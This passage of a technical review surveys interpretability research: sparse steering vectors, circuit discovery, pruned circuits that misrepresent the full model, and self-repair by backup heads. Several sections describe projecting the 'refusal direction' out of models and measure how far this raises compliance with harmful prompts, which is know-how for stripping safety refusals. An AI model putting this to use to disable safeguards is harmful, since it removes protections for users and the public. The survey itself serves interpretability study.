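A part of a steering vector that adds very little to its length can still have a large effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) looks for the directions along which the model's response to steering has the most curvature. In typical settings, removing these "sharp" directions shortened the vector by less than 3%, yet they accounted for a disproportionate share of the difference between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities. Steering along them alone reversed the intended behaviour in every condition the paper tested.

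### The connections that carry the push

Cheng and colleagues also asked which connections carry the vector's effect to the output. They scored the edges from the steering layer onwards with EAP-IG and built circuits from the highest-scoring ones. Reaching a faithfulness of 0.85 took 900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma (10%), 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama (11%) and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen (8%). They based faithfulness on the logit difference between the steered and unsteered choice of token, at positions where the two choices differed. It therefore reflects the wording of the response and doesn't directly measure whether the model refuses.

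The complement of the circuit had near-zero faithfulness at every circuit size tested, and random circuits twice as large as the chosen one stayed below 10% faithfulness in the models where they were tested. So the top edges look necessary as well as sufficient, unlike the top entries of the vector. Different entries can apparently substitute for one another because they feed the same edges. In Gemma and Llama, vectors from three methods pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, yet a circuit found with one vector worked for the others.

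Almost none of the highest-scoring edges led to queries or keys. This could have been a false negative, since gradient-based scores are often too low for both. Cheng and colleagues checked by freezing all attention weights at their unsteered levels during steering. Steering performance fell by 8.83% on average, and by 64% when they instead froze the values that the heads move between tokens. The low scores were mostly right, although freezing the attention weights in Llama reduced steering's effect on harmful prompts by 15%.

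### Cutting a projection

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, studied refusal by projecting out the refusal direction. To find which earlier components write this direction into the residual stream, they started with every attention and MLP block before a chosen layer, treating each block as one component. They repeatedly dropped the block that seemed to matter least, and stopped when another removal would reduce compliance with harmful prompts by more than five percentage points. They then restricted the projection to the direction's largest coordinates.

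The table gives compliance with harmful prompts as a percentage of the rate under the full projection. The last column shows the complement test on blocks, in which Siu and colleagues projected the direction out of only the blocks they had discarded.

| Model | Blocks kept | Kept blocks | Kept blocks, about half the coordinates | Discarded blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 88% | 86% | 1.6% |
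| Phi-4 Mini | 38% | 97% | 93% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 101% | 99% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28% | 91% | 88% | 34.6% |

(The paper's abstract describes the figures for half the coordinates as shares of the kept blocks' effect, but its results table gives them as shares of the full effect.)

In Gemma and Phi, the discarded blocks have almost no effect by themselves. Siu and colleagues suggest that Mistral and Qwen encode refusal more redundantly. But these percentages don't subtract the rate at which the models comply without steering. Siu and colleagues measured about 11% compliance in both Mistral and Qwen after projecting out a random direction, which should have almost no effect. If 11% is close to the unsteered rate, the discarded blocks recover about 7% of the effect in Mistral and 27% in Qwen. Qwen's kept blocks recover about 90% on the same scale, so the two parts sum to about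 117%, which indicates redundancy. The evidence for redundancy in Mistral is much weaker.

Siu and colleagues added up how much each kept block writes along the refusal direction and found that together these blocks account for only 50% to 63% of it. The other 37% to 50% comes from blocks whose individual contributions were too small to survive the pruning. Removing only the kept blocks' share is still enough to change the behaviour.

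The selection is somewhat arbitrary. When Siu and colleagues broke ties at random, between 8 and 12 blocks appeared in every run and the others varied, but performance changed little. A looser threshold in the first stage of pruning lowered performance more. In Qwen, it reduced the set from 12 blocks to 9 and compliance from 89% to 69%.

Trimming can also reduce side effects. In Phi, projecting the direction out of every earlier block lowered scores by 22 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 28 points on GSM8k, a set of school math problems. Using only the kept blocks and coordinates reduced the drops to about 2 points on MMLU and 1 point on GSM8k.

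### Is "about half the coordinates" sparse?

Siu and colleagues kept the fewest coordinates that held 95% of each refusal direction's squared length, which was 51% to 54% of them. They see this as a sign that refusal aligns with the axes of the residual stream. The refusal directions do have a few unusually large entries, but a random direction would need nearly as many coordinates to reach 95%. If its entries follow a normal distribution, it would need the largest 55%.

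Their main control doesn't settle the question. They rotated the refusal direction at random, kept the same number of its largest coordinates, and projected out the result. This produced 0.6% to 11.2% of the full effect on compliance, compared with 97% to 102% for the original direction. But they rotated only the direction, not the activations. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, a randomly rotated direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the original, so projecting it out would barely affect refusal even if every coordinate were kept.

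A fairer control would express the direction and the activations in a random basis, keep the largest half of the direction's coordinates, and then project. Those coordinates would hold about 93% of the squared length, so the projection would still remove most of the signal. If steering still worked, the half-size mask's success would not depend on the model's axes.

### Why the two sets of numbers differ

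Cheng and colleagues could cut 85% to 96% of a steering vector's entries and still steer the model, while Siu and colleagues report needing about half of the entries. One hypothesis for the difference is that adding a trimmed vector can still steer the model, but projecting out a trimmed vector leaves part of the signal in place.

The second half of this hypothesis is true by arithmetic. Let d be the refusal direction scaled to length 1, m a mask that keeps some coordinates and sets the others to zero, and t the share of d's squared length in the coordinates it keeps. An appendix to the paper by Siu and colleagues gives the trimmed projection as

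h′ = h − (d·h)(m⊙d)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Taking the product with d gives

d·h′ = (1 − t)(d·h)

A mask with t = 0.95 leaves 5% of the signal, and one with t = 0.5 leaves half. (The paper's main text applies the mask to the activation instead, which leaves the same share of the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts at the layer where the direction was measured.) This also explains why, in the paper, projecting with only the smaller half of the coordinates hardly works. Those coordinates hold 5% of the squared length, so that projection leaves 95% of the signal and would hardly work in almost any model.

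Adding a trimmed vector also leaves a remainder. Subtracting the full r at strength one moves the average harmful activation to the harmless average. Subtracting the trimmed r closes only a fraction t of that gap along r, so it leaves the same 1 − t. However, a researcher can raise the strength when adding a vector, which an ordinary projection doesn't allow. With t = 0.5, doubling the strength closes the gap. Cheng and colleagues set the strength to one, so this advantage can't explain their results.

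Most of the difference probably comes from two other choices: where to stop cutting and how to rank the coordinates. Siu and colleagues chose the 95% threshold in advance, but steering can work with fewer than half the coordinates. They report that around 10% keep up to half of the effect. Cheng and colleagues found similar results on the same model, Gemma 2 2B, when they ranked entries by size. In their study, 16% of the entries recovered 76% of the effect, and 5% recovered 23%. Their very high figures come from ranking by gradients, whereas Siu and colleagues ranked only by size. Neither team tried both operations on the same trimmed vector, so there is still no direct test of the hypothesis.

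The figures for components aren't comparable, because the 10% of edges come after the steering layer and carry the steering vector's effect to the output, while the 28% to 48% of blocks come before the layer where the direction was measured and help produce it. Counting whole blocks also tends to raise the share, because a block counts in full even if only one of its heads matters.

### Choosing a few neurons together

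In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) start with individual neurons instead of trimming a finished vector. Their neurons are the coordinates of each attention head's output before the model projects it into the residual stream. They tested 12 tasks, such as translating a word from English to French or naming a country's capital, in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They aimed to make a model perform a task without showing it any examples.

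The method measures how each neuron's average value differs between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none. It estimates each neuron's effect by multiplying this difference by a modified gradient similar to RelP's, then selects the neurons with the highest estimates. It then recalculates the effects with the current intervention in place, adjusts the selection and the strength of each neuron, and repeats this for up to 50 steps.

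Intervening on 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the total, gave an average accuracy of 86% to 98%, depending on the model and type of task, compared with 1% to 28% without intervention. Using only the initial ranking, with one shared strength for all 64 neurons, gave just 53% to 74%. A few neurons can therefore activate a task, but a ranking that scores each neuron separately doesn't reliably find the right ones or the right strengths.

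Ernst and colleagues show why on the translation task in Llama. They sampled neurons from the 16 with the highest estimated effects and intervened on them one at a time. Some of these interventions lowered the logit of the correct word. When they changed neurons in pairs, the best strengths differed between neurons, and the effect of one depended on the strength of the other, so the effects were not additive even among the top 16.

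These results also show the limits of recovered effect as a measure. Function vectors, a standard dense method that adds one vector to the residual stream, averaged 33% to 63% in Llama and Qwen even at the best layer for each task. If function vectors were treated as the full intervention, the 64 neurons would recover more than 100% of its effect. But the optimization searches for any small set of neurons that produces the right answer, so its success shows only that those neurons can trigger the task. The model may or may not rely on them when it learns from examples in a prompt.

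### Splitting a steering vector into SAE features

Passing a steering vector through an SAE and keeping only the most active features can give a misleading list of features, even though this seems a more meaningful way to trim the vector. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) showed this using a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B.

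An SAE computes its feature activations as σ(Wx + b), where W and b are learned and σ sets low values to zero. Training fits the bias b to ordinary activations, which have much larger norms than steering vectors, so b can outweigh Wx when x is a steering vector. When Mayne and colleagues gave the SAE a vector of zeros, the most active feature was the same one as for the corrigibility vector, with a value of 89 compared with 95. Four of the top five features were also the same, so a top-k list from this SAE for a steering vector would mostly reflect the bias.

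Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Some components of ordinary activations are present on every prompt, and the bias partly serves to cancel them. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes those components, so the bias has nothing to cancel, whatever the vector's length.

The second problem is that a steering vector can work by reducing a feature, but an SAE allows only positive activations. Among the features active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts that the vector steers away from. The SAE gives such features a value of zero, so they appear irrelevant. It can also activate the wrong feature in their place. One feature that the vector reduces points almost opposite to another (cosine similarity −0.82). The SAE activated this other feature, even though it was rarely active on either set of prompts.

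Mayne and colleagues proposed decomposing the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting, which keeps the SAE's inputs normal and lets the result include negative values. In later, related work, *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train a small SAE with no decoder bias on the differences between activations, so that differences are its normal input. They used it to find refusal-related parts inside a vector for unsafe responses, and removing those parts changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

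Other methods build the steering vector from SAE features, and their results also depend on how those features are scored. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to the input from features that affect the output, and attributes earlier disappointing results to choosing the wrong features. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) notes that the features easiest to interpret do not always steer well, and instead selects features by how often they activate on texts of the desired kind. In tests that steered Llama 3.1 8B to ask a particular type of question, this method matched the target better than a simpler SAE method for six of seven types, but stronger steering made the text less fluent.

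## Does a small pruned circuit do what the whole model does?

Steering adds a vector to a model's representation, whereas pruning ablates everything outside a circuit to test whether the model can still perform a task. Circuits of a few dozen components can give the right answer almost every time. But a pruned circuit can compute those answers in a way the whole model doesn't, even if it has a high faithfulness score.

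### Three ways to find a circuit

Researchers first found circuits largely by hand, patching one connection after another. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are units such as attention heads and MLP blocks, and whose edges carry one node's output to a later node. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output:

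1. Take a node and one of its incoming edges.
2. Replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, leaving all earlier removals in place.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the pruned graph's.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

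One test task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The ACDC algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier manual work had found all 68. But Conmy and colleagues say the algorithm is not robust. In one case, the order in which it visited edges changed the result. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly with corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros.

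ACDC applies the threshold to each edge separately, comparing the graph with its own previous version, so the accepted increases add up to the final divergence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a run of ACDC on Pythia-1.4B for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and must predict D. With a threshold of 0.00063, ACDC removed about 78,500 of 80,581 edges, and the divergence on separate prompts was 0.50, about 800 times the threshold. The total could have reached about 50 if every removal had added the full threshold, so most removals either did almost nothing or offset one another.

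A second approach is to learn which edges to keep, all at once. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge a mask z between 0 and 1, and the receiving node gets

z · (normal value) + (1 − z) · (value on the corrupted prompt)

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's and reduce the number of edges. At the end, each mask is rounded to 0 or 1. On a varied version of the "Mary" and "John" task, this method found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at the same faithfulness. About 1,550 of CodeLlama-13B's 3.88 million edges were enough to match the full model on simple Boolean expressions.

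The third approach is a plain top-k intervention. Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of every SAE feature, keep those above a threshold, and then filter the edges between them in the same way, without a search. Lowering the threshold gives a larger circuit. But a circuit small enough to read may leave out most of the behaviour. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete", they raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand. That circuit had 86 nodes, some of them SAE error terms, and a faithfulness of 0.21.

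Searching for a circuit can work far better than ranking edges and keeping the top ones, even when both circuits are the same size. On the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC circuits in four Pythia models of 160 million parameters or more gave the right token 88% to 96% of the time. Circuits with the same number of edges, chosen by highest EAP-IG score, did so 2% to 15% of the time. The paper notes that ranking scores each edge independently, so the top edges may not form a working path. The ranked circuits needed 2 to 5 times as many edges to reach half of the full model's accuracy.

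### Two hundred neurons

Ranking works well in some cases. The best example is the circuit of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked neurons by RelP score on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest, and replaced all the others with their averages. They counted a neuron separately at each token position. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each position, so the circuit's size is less than 0.05% of the number of neurons at a single position.

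Faithfulness and completeness were both nearly perfect on 40 held-out pairs per task, which is strong evidence that the small circuit does what the whole model does. The 200 neurons could do the task when the other neurons were held at their averages, and the others failed without them. Using MLP activations instead of MLP outputs helped keep the circuit small, even when the researchers had no matching pairs of prompts to compare.

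The two hundred neurons are only part of the mechanism, though. The test ablates only neurons, so the attention heads keep running, and they have to carry the subject's number to the verb. The connections between neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons themselves. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed edges instead, their best method needed about 100,000 edges, a tenth of the candidates, to reach just over 80% faithfulness.

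A harder task gives a larger circuit. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the total of the top five logits, which left 257. They picked 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. One neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

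These results show that the neurons can control the answer in ways that fit their labels, but not that the 23 neurons are enough to produce it. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Training a model to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the tail of small weights during training. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. These models learn to work without the weights that are set to zero, whereas cutting the small weights from an ordinary model would remove something it had learned to use.

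The researchers at OpenAI trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. They then pruned each model by learning masks that switched each node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a single read from or write to the residual stream) on or off. They trained the masks to minimize the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. Nodes that were off stayed at their average value over the training data. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

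At the same task loss, circuits in the weight-sparse models had roughly 16 times fewer edges than circuits in dense models that predict text equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. One neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

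Gao and colleagues also ablated only the circuit's nodes. This badly damaged the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. They then used a circuit to predict mistakes. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, a model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score because it comes from testing the whole model on inputs that weren't used for pruning.

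Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match frontier models.

### Circuits that the model doesn't use

In February 2026, a researcher repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories, and the main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, choosing between a period and a question mark, only some of them did. The circuits also looked interpretable, but they often worked differently from the original models.

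The first sign that a pruned circuit might not do what the whole model does came from a nonsense task. Normally, the model completes "when Rita went home," with "she", and a circuit of about 10 nodes does this well. The researcher changed the targets so that the right answer was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. No sensible model would write this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Pruning kept the original weights and only chose which nodes to leave on.

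Choosing which nodes to keep is a form of training. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes out of 1,000, and some of those subsets will compute things that the whole network never does. Earlier work on image models found that masking alone could make even a network with random weights perform well. The nonsense circuit was three times as large as the real one, which is somewhat reassuring, but a researcher who saw only its size and score would have no reason to reject it.

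The ordinary pronoun circuit gives the right pronoun but leaves out the step by which the original model finds the name. In the original model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of that head's queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the values the head moves are large only at names.

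Individual nodes also changed roles. One node was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names after pruning. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but in the original model its activity at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Anyone who labelled these nodes from the pruned circuit would be wrong about what they do in the original model.

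The pruned circuit failed most clearly at generalizing. The task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules give the right answer: match the first name's gender, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. If both names are male, only the first rule works. The full model was right on 89% of the mixed sentences and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly follow the first rule.

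The researcher pruned this model 100 times, changing only the random starting masks and the order of the data. In 77 runs the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15 on mixed sentences. Many of those 77 gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender sentences, which suggests that they had kept only the second rule. Others generalized well. A researcher who pruned once and tested only on mixed sentences could not tell which kind of circuit they had found.

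### How normalization can hide a missing tail

The normalization step just before the logits may be part of the explanation. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If pruning removes most of what the nodes write, the residual stream vector gets shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and scales up whatever remains.

Suppose 100 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, in a residual stream of length 20. Together they write 10, so after normalization the answer's component is 10/20 = 0.5. If we keep only five of these nodes and set everything else to zero, they write 0.5 in total, but the vector's length drops to 1, so the component is still 0.5/1 = 0.5. The recovered effect is 100%, although the five nodes supply only 5% of what the full model writes in that direction.

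One way to expose this is to freeze the normalization by dividing the pruned model's vector by the number the full model would have used. The five nodes then give 0.5/20 = 0.025, or 5% of the original effect. Another way is a complement test, which removes the five nodes from the full model. The length is still about 20, so the other 95 nodes give 9.5/20 = 0.475, or 95% of the original effect.

In the replication, the residual stream was indeed smaller after pruning, and freezing the normalization led to much larger circuits at the same loss. Freezing did not solve the whole problem. Circuits found this way did better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. The researcher tuned the pruning settings separately for each model, so luck in tuning may explain some of the difference between them.

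### Does it matter what replaces the ablated parts?

The critique is also limited because its circuits came from zero ablation, while Gao and colleagues replaced ablated nodes with their averages. The researcher had switched to zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed around 100 nodes, about ten times as many. Averages should also weaken the normalization effect, since ablated nodes still add a typical amount to the vector, so it shrinks less. The results are therefore evidence against choosing a pruning method because it gives the smallest circuits, but provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training works.

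Gao and colleagues don't claim that testing a circuit with averages is conclusive. A stricter test would replace each discarded node with any value it takes on ordinary text, and in early experiments this was much harder for their circuits to pass. They do argue that averages give more complete circuits than patching between paired prompts. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them never disturbs the part of the model that tracks the name, and a circuit can omit that part without performing worse.

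In the replication, the researcher ablated nodes in the original model one at a time and listed the 20 or so whose removal raised the loss most. Every pruned circuit examined was missing many of them. But the missing nodes were often active on nearly all text, and may only keep later activations in their usual range, like the massive activations that models need as constants.

### Random and adversarial ablation

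All of these methods test only the case where every discarded component is off. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this test is too easy to pass. Suppose component A raises the right answer's logit by 3 and component B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look negligible, but removing either one alone shifts it by 3. With thousands of components to choose from, a pruning method can find many combinations that cancel like this.

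Their alternative requires the output to stay the same no matter which of the discarded components are on. They work with weights instead of activations, and write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents. For every token, a second network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. The test multiplies the subcomponent by a mask m, which can be anything from g to 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 must stay fully on, while one with g = 0 can be on, off or partly on.

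Trying every combination is impossible, so they sample masks in two ways. Stochastic ablation draws masks at random, while adversarial ablation uses gradient ascent to search for the ones that change the output most. With A and B above, random masks typically shift the logit by about 1.2, and adversarial masks shift it by the full 3. Training penalizes both kinds of error, which raises the importance of A and B until neither counts as negligible.

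Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which about 205 mattered for a typical token. Keeping only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 2.71 to 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% of its training compute. Even here, the small set loses a good deal of what the model learned. This test is broader than the ones above, where each circuit had to do only one task.

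Braun and colleagues also compared pruning with and without the adversary on the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Pruning with adversarial masks left 150 subcomponents. Pruning without random or adversarial masks left far fewer, and the result often looked readable, but it tended to predict the right word almost every time, much better than the full model. They take this as further evidence that such circuits misrepresent the model, and they expect the same problem in much of the earlier work on finding circuits with masks.

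The 150-subcomponent circuit isn't an exact copy of the model either. With the discarded parts switched off, it gives "her" a probability of 1.000, probably because of the pruning target. Each circuit was pruned to predict the right answer, as in Gao and colleagues' work, so a circuit scores better if it is more confident than the model. ACDC and Edge Pruning instead prune the circuit to match the model's own probabilities. That target at least rules out this kind of improvement, and it would make the nonsense task impossible to set.

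No one yet knows how strong the adversary should be. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the divergence between the decomposed model and the original was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so the output no longer resembled the original's. That doesn't prove that the discarded parts were important, because an adversary can combine many small effects that would otherwise mostly cancel. If 500 discarded components each raise a logit by 0.1 and another 500 each lower it by 0.1, random masks typically shift the logit by about 0.9, but an adversary that switches off only the second group shifts it by 50. Braun and colleagues say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. A partial remedy is to make the adversary use one set of masks for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit the noise in each text separately.

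### Keeping nodes or keeping edges

A circuit's score also depends on whether the test keeps only the chosen edges or every edge leaving the chosen nodes. Suppose an attention head feeds 50 later components, and ACDC keeps two of those 50 edges. An edge-level test leaves only those two intact, while a source-level test leaves all 50 intact because the head belongs to the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the source-level test as standard practice and measures how much it inflates a circuit's score.

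The researchers extracted 75 ACDC circuits for the copying task from five Pythia models, using prompts made of rarer or more common words. For each model, they took the edges that appeared under all five conditions and tested this shared core at both the edge level and the source level. Accuracy was higher at the source level, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. In Pythia-1.4B, the core scored about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level. A researcher who saw only the source-level score would conclude that the core was nearly the whole mechanism.

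The main tests by Arora and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues keep whole nodes, so their scores may benefit in a similar way. This fits the finding that 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores while 100,000 edges gave just over 80%. Weight-sparse models limit this benefit because their nodes have few edges. For example, the two neurons and two attention channels central to the string-closing circuit have only 41 edges between them, and the circuit uses 9.

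Even at the edge level, different circuits can score well on the same task. The researchers repeated each extraction three times with new words of the same kind. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit did about as well on the others' prompts as on its own. Removing a circuit from the model nearly always brought accuracy to zero, so the circuits also passed the test for necessity. But many of their individual edges were replaceable, because the model has other routes that do the same work. Edges that appeared under at least three of the five conditions were more informative. In the four larger models, adding them to the shared core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits.

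## Why can removing the most important components have little effect?

Removing the highest-ranked components from a model sometimes hardly changes its behaviour, even when those components were producing the answer. Often this is because other components partly make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair distorts any ranking based on ablation. A component scores low if others can replace it, and the replacements also score low because removing them has little effect while the original component is still in place.

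### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case comes from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the "Mary" and "John" task, where the model has to name the person who receives a drink from John. That person, Mary, is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. The circuit works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) bring this information to the last position, where it steers later heads away from "John".
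3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The three name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues tested whether a head copies whatever name it attends to, each name mover succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to the name but lower its logit.

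Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, to check for copies they had missed. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again in the ablated model and found other heads now writing the answer. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these looked much like ordinary name movers. The other four behaved differently, including two that attended equally to both names.

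The researchers suspected that dropout was the cause, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer could contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the answer's logit also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

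*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured where the recovery comes from in GPT-2 small. The table shows how much each group of heads writes directly towards the right name and away from the wrong one.

| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

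Parts of the model other than attention heads supply the remainder. The backups recovered about 1.1 of the loss, and the other heads recovered about 1.2. Those other heads include the negative name movers, whose opposing effect shrinks once the name movers are gone. So the backups provided only about half of the recovery.

Ablating the name movers alone lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and ablating the backups alone lowered it by 0.30. Ablating both groups lowered it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

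### Two heads that both score zero

In an invented example, head A writes 4 units towards the right answer, and head B writes 4 only if A is absent. Ablating either head alone leaves the output at 4, because the other head supplies it. Ablating both reduces the output to 0. A ranking based on ablating one head at a time would therefore give both heads a score of zero.

Adding head C, which always writes 1, brings the total to 5. Ablation ranks C first with a score of 1, and A and B tie at zero. A researcher who kept only the top head would conclude that A and B are negligible, even though C produces only 1 of the 5 units.

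If we rank the heads by what each writes in the intact model, A scores 4, C scores 1 and B scores 0. Head A alone produces 4 of the 5 units, so its faithfulness is 0.8. But removing A from the full model still leaves all 5 units, so completeness is 1.0 when it should be near zero. We have to remove A and B together to eliminate most of the behaviour, and neither ranking places those two heads at the top.

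Gradient-based estimates can miss both components. Suppose B makes up exactly what A lacks, so that lowering A from 4 to 3 makes B write 1. The output doesn't respond to small changes in A, so A's gradient is zero. B writes nothing while A is intact, so ablating B doesn't change its value, and its estimated effect is also zero. The GradDrop correction can give A a nonzero score by blocking the gradient path through B, but B still scores zero.

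Apparent repair can also come from the choice of measure. If three heads each contribute 2 to a total logit difference of 6, ablating one reduces the difference to 4, but the answer is still right, so accuracy doesn't change. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* shows that redundant components can produce this pattern without a repair mechanism.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

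*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The table shows how the output changes for a gate with two inputs and a full output of 4.

| Gate | Remove one input | Remove both | Restore one after removing both |
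|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| ADDER | −2 | −4 | +2 |

In Heimersheim and Nanda's logic-gate example, removing one input at a time misses OR gates, and restoring one at a time misses AND gates. Both methods detect ADDER gates.

This affects circuit-finding methods in different ways. Edge attribution patching scores every edge in the intact model, so on this account it misses all the inputs of OR gates. A greedy search such as ACDC removes the first input it tests, because the output doesn't change, and keeps the other, because removing both would change the output. Learned masks also tend to keep one input, and which one depends on their starting values. One input is enough for a faithful circuit, and dropping the other keeps the circuit small.

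Chen and colleagues address this by searching in both directions. They label edges found only by removal as AND, edges found only by restoration as OR, and edges found both ways as ADDER. In GPT-2 small, they compared circuits from the combined search with ordinary circuits that had the same number of edges. The combined circuits were about as faithful, but removing them from the model did more damage, so they were more complete. The gain was largest for edge attribution patching. On the "Mary" and "John" task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as we would expect if those heads back each other up. But the labels are somewhat fragile. Some ADDER edges get the wrong label if one search keeps many more edges than the other, so the researchers kept the two circuits about the same size.

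Under ablation, heads A and B behave like the inputs of an OR gate, but restoration may still miss B. Restoring B means copying in its value from the normal run. If B always writes 4 and a later component doesn't use it while A is present, the copied value restores the output. If B writes nothing while A is working, there is nothing to copy, and B scores zero under both ablation and restoration. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are in between, because in the intact model they already write about a third as much as they do after the name movers are removed.

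### Scoring again after removing the main heads

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Their construction, scaled to match the two-head example, is

output = 4 · [q + (1 − q) · b]

Here q is 1 if the main components are present and 0 if not. The backup's activation, b, is normally 1 and is 0 after ablation. A third component, n, also has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula.

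In the intact model q = 1, so the output is 4 whatever b is, and the gradient with respect to b is 4(1 − q) = 0. The backup and n therefore have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score computed only from these is the same for both. When q = 0, the output is 4b, so ablating the backup removes all 4 units, while ablating n still has no effect.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, follows directly from this. The researcher removes a known main set S and scores every other component u by how much its effect grows:

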